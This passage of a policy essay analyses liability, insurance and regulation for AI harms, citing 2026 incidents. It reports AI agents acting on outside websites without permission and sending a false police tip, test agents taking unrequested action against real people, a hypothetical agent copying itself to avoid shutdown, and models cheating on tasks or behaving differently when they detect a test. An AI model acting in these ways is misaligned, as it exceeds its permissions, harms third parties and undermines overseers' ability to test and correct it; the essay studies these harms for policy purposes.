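| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| New South Wales website (OpenAI) | June | 29 September | By 2 October |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

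None of the affected organizations appears to have noticed the agents' activity on its own. If the developers had kept quiet, the probability of a lawsuit would likely have been zero in every case.

These cases do not show how large q is in general, because they include only incidents that developers found and disclosed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes their real-world impact as "minimal". An agent that deleted patient records would presumably attract attention much sooner, so the incidents are better evidence about small or hidden harms than about disasters.

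The developers also took precautions without waiting for a lawsuit. Anthropic turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Reputation and the fear of regulation can deter a company even when q is low, but only once the incident becomes known.

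### Multiplying damages

When the chance of suit, q, is low, the standard correction is to raise damages above the harm, h. If courts award h/q instead of h, the injurer expects to pay q × h/q = h, as if every victim had sued. If the harm is $1 million and the chance of suit is 10%, damages should be $10 million. Shavell would limit such awards to injurers who are likely to escape liability, such as a firm that dumps toxic waste at night.

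To apply the formula, a court has to know q, which depends on how much harm never led to a suit. If q is 10% but the court believes it is 20%, it will award $5 million, and the developer will expect to pay for only half the harm. If the court believes q is 5%, it will award $20 million. The developer will then expect to pay for twice the harm, and under strict liability it may spend too much on care or abandon a useful product. No multiplier can correct for harm that always goes unnoticed, because nobody will sue over it.

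A multiplier could also discourage developers from disclosing harm. Once a developer has told a victim what happened, the victim is much more likely to sue, so damages should be close to the actual harm. If courts multiplied damages even then, developers would have a strong reason not to tell victims.

American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, but the Supreme Court has limited them. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages where compensation was $1 million, and indicated that few awards far above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional. At nine to one, total damages are ten times the harm, just enough to correct for a q of 10%. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case.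 The multiplier comes close to doing this, because it makes the defendant pay for the victims who never sued.

The developer's assets set another limit, because a low q can make a company judgment-proof against the multiplied award even if it could pay for the harm itself. With a 10% chance of suit, damages for $1 million of harm would have to be $10 million. A company with $4 million could not pay that, so it would expect to pay at most $400,000.

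### Pooling small claims

A class action lets one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. The shopping agent's 200,000 customers together have claims worth $10 million, enough to attract a lawyer who works for a share of the award. American courts generally require that the class members' common questions outweigh their individual ones, which is easier to show if an agent overcharged everyone in the same way than if a chatbot gave each person different bad advice. Customers may also have accepted terms of service that require them to bring disputes one by one before a private arbitrator, and the Supreme Court has largely upheld such terms.

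A public authority can sue without recruiting victims. For instance, state attorneys general in the United States can act against deceptive business practices that cost each consumer only a few dollars. They can often demand documents from a company before suing, which makes it easier to trace the harm. But they can afford to bring only a limited number of cases, and they may prefer those that attract publicity.

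Class actions and public suits work well against diffuse harm because they address the reason victims don't sue. They do much less for harm that nobody has noticed. In the Medicare case, the victim was a national government with ample means to sue, but it still depended on an email from OpenAI to learn of the harm.

### Proving causation

Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the harm is above 50%. Suppose 100 users of a medical chatbot suffer a complication that costs each of them $10,000. The chatbot's advice caused 30 of the complications and the other 70 would have happened anyway, but nobody can tell which are which. The probability that the chatbot caused any given user's complication is 30%, so all 100 users would lose in court, and the developer would pay nothing for $300,000 of harm. If the chatbot had caused 70 of the complications,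 all 100 users would win, and the developer would pay $1 million for $700,000 of harm.

Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability of causation. Each patient in the original example would then receive 30% of $10,000, and the developer would pay $300,000 in total. If better testing halved the number of complications that the chatbot caused, from 30 to 15, there would be 85 patients, each with a 15/85 probability of causation. The developer would then pay $150,000, so its savings would equal the harm it had prevented. Shavell shows that proportional liability gives the right incentives in general if courts can estimate how risky the product is.

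If several firms sell similar products, courts sometimes use each firm's market share as the probability that it caused the harm. This weakens the incentive to be safer than competitors. A voice-cloning company with 30% of the market would pay 30% of the cost of untraceable frauds even if its consent check stopped nearly every fraudster.

Proportional liability is designed for cases in which either the defendant or something else caused the harm. It works less well when two parties caused the harm together, for example because a chatbot gave bad advice and the clinic using it failed to check. If the developer and the clinic are strictly liable and each pays half, the developer would not take a $60,000 precaution that prevents $100,000 of expected harm, because the precaution would save it only $50,000 in damages. Under negligence, a careless developer would owe the full amount if the clinic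 was careful. Shavell therefore finds negligence better than strict liability when injurers act independently, as long as the court can set the right standard of care for each.

Lawmakers can also reverse the burden of proof. The court then presumes that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, and the developer has to prove otherwise. Tran sees growing recognition of victims' difficulties with evidence in the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive and in the AI Liability Directive, which the EU proposed but never adopted. A reversed burden gives the developer, which has the best access to the evidence, a reason to produce it. But a developer that cannot disprove causation may have to pay for harm it did not cause. This matters less under negligence, because a careful developer owes nothing if courts judge care accurately.

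### Logs and incident reports

AI may also raise the chance that whoever causes harm is held liable. Most accidents leave an incomplete record, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can store every prompt, every output and every step an agent takes. According to Kahn, Anthropic seems to have discovered the visa forms and the false tip by going back through such logs. Information Age reports that OpenAI found the Medicare incident by reviewing "billions" of past agent runs. Logs can also help trace harm and prove causation, because they can show which model acted and what the user had asked it to do. In that respect, a claim against an AI developer could be easier to prove than one against a polluter.

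But logs are useful only if someone keeps and searches them, and the search can be expensive. OpenAI put the cost of reviewing 50 petabytes of records at more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases, or about one in 120 million, in which its models had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. A company that expects to pay for whatever harm it finds has little reason to spend so much on searching. And if a fraudster downloads a model and runs it on a private computer, the developer has no logs to search.

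A law can require developers to keep logs and report incidents. Both duties are mandates, since they apply whether or not anyone has sued, but they also make liability work better. Victims can learn from the reports that they may have a claim and use the logs to help prove it.

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) reviewed the government's response to the Medicare incident in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. According to the review, developers can best see how their models behave, and OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in timing and method. PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November 2026 but did not create a reporting duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*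 (2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and liability as separate gaps in the country's rules. Kahn reports that the White House ordered frontier developers to disclose known incidents immediately and help those affected repair any damage.

A reporting duty needs a penalty large enough that reporting an incident costs a developer less than hiding it. In the earlier example of a $1 million harm with a 10% chance of suit, a developer that stays silent expects to pay $100,000, while one whose report makes a suit certain pays $1 million. If concealment is discovered only in the 10% of cases that lead to a suit, the fine for it must be at least $9 million. Damages and fine then add up to $10 million, the same as under the multiplier, but only developers that hid an incident pay that much. If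 regulators also audited logs, so that half of all concealed incidents were discovered and led to a suit, a fine of $1 million would be enough.

The duty must also give developers a reason to look for harm. A deadline that runs from the day of discovery could have cut most of the 29 or more days that OpenAI took to notify Services Australia after finding the Medicare incident. In Philadelphia, it could have cut at most nine of the 81 days, because Anthropic took the other 72 to find the false tip. Only a duty to review agents' logs promptly would have shortened those 72 days.

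## What if the developer cannot pay for the harm?

Even if every victim knows who caused the harm and can prove it, a company cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an injurer who has $30,000 and may cause $100,000 of harm. The injurer can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 of harm does not affect their decisions.

An injurer that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care and does too much of the activity. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm. If the plant has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, the expected harm is $50 million, but the utility expects to pay only $1 million, which is 1% of its assets. It will build the plant for a profit of $2 million before damages, even though the expected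 net loss to society is $48 million.

When injurers can't pay for all the harm they cause, negligence deters carelessness better than strict liability does, just as it does when suits are rare. Suppose a $2,000 precaution cuts the risk of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. Under strict liability, an injurer with $30,000 would skip the precaution, because it would reduce their expected damages by only $1,500. Under negligence, they would take it, because they would expect to pay $3,000 in damages without it and nothing with it. An injurer with less than $20,000 would skip it under either rule. Negligence doesn't stop injurers from doing too much of the activity, because careful injurers pay nothing for the 5% risk that remains.

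### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, a start-up whose users chat with AI characters, was valued at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging that her 14-year-old son had died by suicide because of his conversations with its chatbots. Other families also sued. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

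In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits, including the best-known cases, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Garcia's agreement included Google and both Character.AI founders, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not disclose the amounts, so it is unclear how much Google contributed. Having a rich co-defendant may have helped these families a great deal. One of the remedies Shavell lists for the judgment-proof problem is to extend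 liability to others who have assets and some control over the injurer.

People with unresolved claims are in a weaker position. In December, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reported that Character.ai still faced private lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm. The company asked the bankruptcy court to let it sell its assets free of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, claimants will generally have to seek payment from what is left of the old company, because the new owner will not take on its liabilities.

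Character.AI's bankruptcy may leave little money for people with injury claims against the company. The winning bid for its platform was worth over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and certain other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, so the two sales would raise about $45 million. The company had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and people with injury claims usually share what remains with the other unsecured creditors.

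The lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that the company was losing $8–9 million a month by August 2026 and had spent $56.1 million on computing since January. A company in such financial trouble has little left to lose from another lawsuit. But the suits may have made it more careful while it still had money. In late 2025, under pressure from families and regulators, it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters.

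### A disaster too large for any company

A very large developer could pay for nearly any ordinary accident, but perhaps not for a catastrophe. For example, a hypothetical developer with assets of $1.75 trillion might have a model that could cause $5 trillion of harm. If the probability of suit is 0.8, the developer expects to pay 0.8 × $1.75 trillion, or $1.4 trillion, if the disaster happens, which is 28% of the harm.

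Suppose a precaution would cut the risk of this disaster by one percentage point. It would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $14 billion, so the developer would not take it if it cost $20 billion. If a suit were certain, the saving would rise only to $17.5 billion. Multiplying damages would not increase the saving, because the developer would already lose everything it had if it were sued.

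The calculation is too optimistic because it treats the developer's market value as money that victims could collect. Market value is mostly what investors will pay for a share of future profits. After a disaster, customers may leave, the government may shut down the model and key staff may quit. The company could sell its chips and data centres, but perhaps at low prices if the disaster had hurt the whole industry, and lenders with collateral would be paid before victims.

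Suppose the disaster destroys 60% of the developer's value before anyone sues. Victims could then collect at most $700 billion, or 14% of their losses. The deterrent does not shrink in the same way, because shareholders also lose the other $1.05 trillion. Lawsuits add an expected loss of 0.8 × $700 billion, or $560 billion, which brings the total to $1.61 trillion, or 32% of the harm. Liability accounts for only about a third of that total, and the rest would deter the developer even if no victim could sue.

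Shareholders may also expect the government to bail the company out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the hope of a bailout, along with competition and overconfidence, among the things that weaken a company's incentive to be careful.

### Punitive damages for near misses

If a company could never pay for a catastrophe, one option is to make it pay for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals that risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes this in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. The victim of the smaller accident would receive ordinary compensation plus punitive damages for the much worse outcome the developer risked.

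In Weil's example, the probability that a system kills a million people is 0.01%, and the probability that it wipes out humanity is a hundred times smaller, or one in a million. To see how an award might work, suppose an AI agent copies itself onto a hospital's servers to avoid being shut down, costing the hospital $5 million. The court finds that, when the developer released the agent, there was a one in 10,000 chance that the same kind of failure would kill a million people, or 100 deaths on average. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected harm is $1 billion.

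The developer pays punitive damages only if a smaller accident happens and leads to a successful suit. If the chance of that was 10% at release, the award must be $10 billion to make the developer's expected payment $1 billion. That expected payment gives the developer a reason to spend up to $1 billion to remove the risk, even though it could never pay for a million deaths.

Weil would also award more punitive damages where the precautions that prevent a smaller accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Better control over agents that copy themselves might do both. Correcting a chatbot's advice about drug doses probably would not reduce the risk of catastrophe, so mistakes of that kind should lead to little or no punitive damages. Without this adjustment, a developer might spend heavily on preventing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely.

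The award may itself be too large to collect. A one in a million chance of extinction means an average of 8,000 deaths among the 8 billion people alive today, or $80 billion of expected harm. With the same 10% chance of a successful suit, the award for that risk alone would be $800 billion. Most developers could not pay that, so the proposal works best for risks that are serious but not extreme.

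American law is a further obstacle. An award of $10 billion for $5 million of harm is a ratio of 2,000 to one, far above the single-digit ratios that the Supreme Court has indicated it will usually accept. Weil acknowledges that the Constitution limits punitive damages and that courts currently award them only for malice or recklessness.

Experts also disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, since developers respond to the award they expect. But this reply is weaker if a developer's assets are limited. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to choose $1 billion or $19 billion. A developer with $10 billion could pay only $10 billion of the larger award, so it would expect to pay $5.5 billion on average.

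The proposal depends most of all on warning events. A smaller accident has to happen before the catastrophe, resemble it closely enough for a court to see the connection, and harm someone who can sue. If the chance of such an accident were 0.1% instead of 10%, the award for the $1 billion risk would have to be $1 trillion. If an AI system behaved well until it was capable of causing a disaster, there would be no smaller accident for which a court could make the developer pay.

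The incidents of 2026 suggest that some kinds of failure do give warnings, but the authorities learned of those incidents only from the developers. Awards of billions of dollars would give developers a far stronger reason to keep quiet, so Weil's proposal would need a reporting duty with correspondingly large penalties.

### Compulsory insurance and bonds

A government can also require a company to arrange the money to pay for harm before it starts operating. The companies that most need liability insurance have little reason to buy it voluntarily. If the injurer in Shavell's example, who has $30,000, bought full cover for $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

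Compulsory insurance corrects a company's decision about whether to do the activity at all, because the premium reflects the whole expected harm. Its effect on care depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose a $2,000 precaution cuts the risk of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. If the insurer can check that the company has taken it, the fair premium falls from $10,000 to $5,000, so the company takes it. If the insurer cannot check, the premium stays the same and the precaution saves the company nothing. An uninsured company with $50,000 would have taken the precaution to protect its own money, so compulsory insurance can make a company less careful.

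An insurer could easily confirm that an AI developer had paid for an outside security test, but it would be harder to tell whether the developer's researchers took the results seriously.

A minimum asset requirement keeps the company's own money at stake, but it can be too strict. Shavell describes a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of harm but has an expected harm of only $100,000. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude firms that would willingly pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, confirms that asset requirements and insurance requirements can both improve decisions but may keep out companies that ought to operate.

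With a bond, the company deposits money in advance or pays a guarantor to promise the money, and the state or the victims can claim it if harm occurs. A mining company, for example, may have to post a bond to ensure it restores the land, and the field evidence on such bonds comes from mining and similar industries. A cash bond doesn't weaken the incentive to be careful, because the company gets its own money back if nothing goes wrong. But it ties up capital. If a developer could earn 8% a year elsewhere and the bond paid 4%, a $10 billion bond would cost it $400 million a year and cover only 0.2% of a $5 trillion disaster.

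Private insurance is also limited, and Weil says liability policies currently tend to stop at around $10 billion. He would let developers show that they can get more coverage, and would use punitive damages only for risks above the amount they could insure.

A safety mandate avoids the need to collect large sums, because a company that can afford the precaution can comply. But Shavell points out that the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and that a company that meets the standard still pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may do too much of the activity.

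### Can insurers act as regulators?

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect companies, fund safety research, charge careless customers more and refuse to cover those who ignore safety standards. But insurance also creates moral hazard: people take less care when somebody else will pay. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asks when the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh moral hazard.

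He argues that insurance can reduce harm only if companies would otherwise be too careless, for example because they could not pay full damages, are overconfident or are racing for customers. He expects insurance to have the most potential for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. Companies already have some reason to limit small risks and harm to customers, since customers can go elsewhere. Even where companies would be too careless, whether insurers reduce harm depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and how the insurance market is organised.

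For frontier AI, Trout recommends a compulsory scheme limited to catastrophic risks, with a single specialised insurer covering a few major developers. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. A single insurer would not have to cut prices or relax its standards to win customers, and it would keep the benefit of any safety research it funded. In a mutual, each developer would also help pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to watch them. However, a few developers who control their only insurer might agree to be lenient with one another.

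Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They draw on the experience of cyber insurance, which many people had hoped would make companies more secure. Insurers often relied on questionnaires that applicants filled in themselves, and they had little evidence about which precautions worked. Earlier research by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that liability could make this lack of evidence worse. After a data breach, lawyers often told investigators not to write down their findings in case a plaintiff obtained the report, so insurers did not learn what had gone wrong.

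Cyber insurers became stricter after losses from ransomware rose sharply around 2020, and many began to insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. These insurers could learn from thousands of claims, but an insurer of AI catastrophes would have few or none, so it would have to judge a developer by its tests and near misses.

Some insurers are instead withdrawing from AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A business whose policy contains such an exclusion would have to pay AI claims itself or buy separate cover. These exclusions mainly affect businesses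 that use AI, but they support Trout's view that insurers will not cover catastrophic AI risks without government intervention.

### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the largest possible accident and companies would not build reactors without insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability and required operators to hold insurance. Today each site must have $500 million of cover from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. Together, these provide roughly $16 billion. If damages exceed that, Congress decides how to compensate victims.

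This gives every operator a financial interest in the safety of the others. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators founded an institute that inspects and rates their plants. Shared liability may have been one motive, but another accident could also have led to stricter rules or turned the public against nuclear power. Operators also need a licence and must meet detailed safety standards, so the American system has never relied on liability alone.

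Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, because the industry does not pay for the worst accidents. But removing a cap does not give an operator the money to pay. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant had unlimited liability but only ¥120 billion of compulsory cover for the site. Compensation for the 2011 disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times that cover. The government had to finance the payments and took control of the company.

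The nuclear model would be harder to apply to frontier AI. A $16 billion pool would cover about 0.3% of a $5 trillion disaster. The nuclear pool spreads the cost over more than 90 US reactors, but there are only a few frontier AI developers. For five of them to cover even a tenth of the harm, each would have to contribute $100 billion, at a time when the disaster might have lowered all their stock prices.

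## Who knows more about the risk, the regulator, the court or the developer?

Insurers can set fair premiums and regulators can set sensible standards only if they can estimate the risk. For a frontier model, someone has to work out how dangerous the model is and what the available precautions would cost. If the model then causes harm, a court applying a negligence rule has to judge whether the developer took reasonable care, given what the developer could have known at the time.

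A regulator that writes a detailed standard has to estimate the danger and the cost of precautions in advance. Under liability, the developer makes both estimates, although in a negligence case a judge or jury reviews them years later.

### What developers know

A developer can study a model for months before outsiders can use it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn that companies may also use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan sees an "enormous asymmetry" of knowledge between frontier developers and almost everyone else, including academic experts in machine learning.

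After release, the developer also sees how people use the model. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In the tests, agents ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, so an outsider who saw only the test results would have thought them less safe than they were.

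Developers also know most about the burden of precautions. They can estimate how much computing a monitoring system needs, how many harmless requests a filter would block, and how much revenue they would lose by delaying a release for three months. A regulator can ask for these figures, but a company that wants to avoid a rule has a reason to exaggerate them.

A developer knows only part of the risk. It may know that its model can find flaws in hospital software without knowing how many hospitals have failed to fix them. It also sees only its own incidents.

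### What public bodies can find out

A regulator can collect incident reports from every company. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their agents had acted on outside websites without permission. A regulator with both sets of reports could have seen that the problem affected more than one company and warned other developers. Governments also have secret intelligence, for example about which hostile groups are looking for help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

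Public bodies can run their own tests too. The UK's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI models can break into them. It designed its recent networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. By December two OpenAI models had solved a much harder network with no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both succeeded in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

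Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The tests therefore show what the model can do, and how fast that is changing, but not how likely a customer is to hack a real company with it. The tests are still valuable to a regulator, which can compare models from different companies on the same network without relying on the companies' own claims.

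Testing can itself cause harm. In one of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only after it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

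A further limit is that models often recognise tests. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded that in 43% of its audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

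The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better or worse in tests. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version (57% against 53%). Fable 5.2's result fits the usual worry that models behave well when they think someone is watching, but the OpenAI models behaved worse in tests. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent only that it was in a test had no significant effect, while telling it the test's purpose changed the results a great deal. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions.

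Regulators can therefore put more trust in a test that shows a dangerous ability than in one that shows good behaviour. A model that breaks into a network during a test has that ability whether or not it recognised the test, but one that declines to cheat may have done so because it guessed that it was being tested. Developers have the same difficulty with their own tests, but they can check the results against real use. A public body can do this only if developers share that data.

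### Weil's argument from disagreement

Some researchers think advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and others think the risk is negligible. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that this disagreement is a reason to prefer liability. A legislature that passes a safety standard imposes costs immediately, so it first has to agree roughly on how large the risk is. If it cannot, it may pass a rule that is far too weak or far too strict, or none at all. A regulator that approves products one by one has to settle the same dispute each time. Under liability, nobody has to settle it in advance, because what developers pay depends on the harm that actually occurs. Weil therefore thinks governments' limited expertise strengthens the case for liability, which uses the companies' own expertise.

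The argument works well for deciding who should pay but less well for deterrence, because a developer responds to the damages it expects, which depend on its own view of the risk. Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $10 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so the developer should take it. But if the developer sincerely believes the chance is only 0.01%, it will leave the precaution out, even if it could pay in full and victims would certainly sue, because it expects to save only $500,000 in damages.

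Under strict liability, this developer would take the precaution only if it thought the chance of disaster was at least 0.2%. Under negligence, 0.1% would be enough if the developer expected a court to require the precaution, because taking it would then remove the threat of damages. Either rule can still work if the developer underestimates the danger by half, but not if it underestimates it a hundredfold. Shavell's extended model, in which the regulator knows about part of the risk that the parties do not, leads to a similar conclusion.

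Competition makes this worse. If five developers disagree about the risk, liability restrains the pessimists most, and the company that worries least will release its system first.

Weil could reply that developers learn from lawsuits. A company that thinks its chatbot gives harmless medical advice will reconsider after losing a few, and so will its competitors. This works for frequent, moderate harms, but a developer cannot learn in time from a catastrophe that has never happened. Compulsory insurance is a better answer, because the developer's premium would depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk. An insurer that put the risk at 1% would charge about $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it, so even a very optimistic developer would save about $50 million in premiums by taking the precaution. This only works if the insurer's estimate is better than the developer's,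 and insurers have almost no data on AI catastrophes.

A mandate depends on the regulator's beliefs about the risk rather than the developer's. A regulator that thinks the risk is 0.01% will not require the precaution either. The case for a mandate is strongest where a public body has evidence that an optimistic developer lacks or ignores.

### Rules that ask for the impossible

Regulators can also be wrong about precautions. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, criticise a draft of the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and imposes duties that companies must meet before selling the riskier ones. The draft required the data behind high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". They object that nobody can tell whether data are free of errors without already knowing the truth. Some data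 are behind paywalls or protected by privacy law, and accurate data go out of date. A rule that effectively demands perfect data might discourage companies from building high-risk systems at all.

They are equally critical of the duty to have humans oversee high-risk systems. Reviewers can check only a sample of what a system produces, so they are likely to miss rare failures. If one output in a million is dangerous, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a dangerous one. People may also react too slowly to prevent harm, and are often less accurate than the system they are supposed to correct.

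Kretschmer and colleagues would replace most of these duties with liability, divided between the developer and the "deployer", the business that uses the system. In their simplest example, a car park uses cameras to read number plates. They would hold the developer liable for failing to update the system if the country changes its plates, but the car park would bear the loss if a driver gets in with a fake plate. If people cause harm by manipulating a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, the developer and deployer would both be liable. A developer could escape liability only by disclosing enough about its data and other inputs.

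The final Act softened the data rule, requiring error-free and complete data only "to the best extent possible". The criticism also applies mainly to rules that tell a company how to build its product. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities and report the results doesn't require the regulator to know what good training data look like. The proposed alternative also gives courts a hard technical task. Before a court could divide the damages for a chatbot's harmful answer, it would have to find out whether outdated data or deliberate manipulation caused it.

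### Can a court judge what was reasonable?

Courts can start immediately because, as Ramakrishnan notes, the common law of torts, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs, applies to a new technology without a new statute. In 2025, for example, the court in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI held that the company's chatbots were products, so product liability law could apply to them. *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do* (2026), a podcast with the American legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, discusses the case for using courts first.

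Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, disagree with scholars who have given up on tort law because nobody can look inside an AI system to see why it did something. They propose a range of legal approaches to AI harms. Ramakrishnan also thinks the "black box" worry is exaggerated. Courts decide whether a driver was careless without examining the driver's brain, and they can judge an AI company by its policies, its testing and its decision to release the system.

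Fathom, an AI policy organisation, replies that judges and juries are not experts and set the standard of care only after someone has been hurt. It sympathises with a juror who has to decide, ten years later, whether a company chose reasonable tests when the field was new and nobody agreed on which to run. By then the answer may be of little use to developers, because their models will have changed completely. Many cases never produce an answer. For example, the families who sued Character.AI settled, so no jury decided what a careful chatbot company would have done.

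How much a court's lack of expertise matters depends on what it has to decide. In Raine v. OpenAI, a family that blames ChatGPT for their son's suicide alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly and that its published safety scorecard shows the model passed. A jury can decide whether a company dropped tests it had planned, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the tests on the scorecard were any good.

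The jury needs expert witnesses for that, and Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs to have trouble finding them. Former employees of the leading developers founded many of the organisations that test frontier models, and may still own shares in those companies. The organisations also rely on developers to give them access to the models voluntarily. He therefore suggests that if a model does something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, a plaintiff should be able to put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

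Weil expects courts in negligence cases to ask only whether AI companies used established safety techniques, not whether they should have built such a model at all. Similarly, when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. This is one reason he prefers strict liability. Ramakrishnan disagrees, pointing out that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use. He has found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he thinks such a defence would invite punitive damages.

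### Making companies reveal what they know

Lawsuits can uncover information. American plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents, and Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawsuits have helped start recalls of dangerous cars. But the prospect of a lawsuit gives a company a reason not to look for risks. If it tests for a danger and finds it, the test report may help victims prove causation and show that the company knew, which exposes it to punitive damages. In other industries, safety regulators push companies to test anyway.

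The same incentive could affect how a developer releases a model. Letting anyone download the model makes misuse easier, but it also leaves the developer with no logs of its use, so victims of a cyberattack will struggle to prove which model the hacker used. Strict liability makes this kind of release more attractive because it increases what the developer owes if harm is traced to its model. Negligence liability does too, but under it a court may also find the risky release careless.

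An information-forcing rule requires a company to disclose what it knows about a risk, or gives it a reason to find out. Three such rules matter most for frontier AI, and some developers are now legally subject to them.

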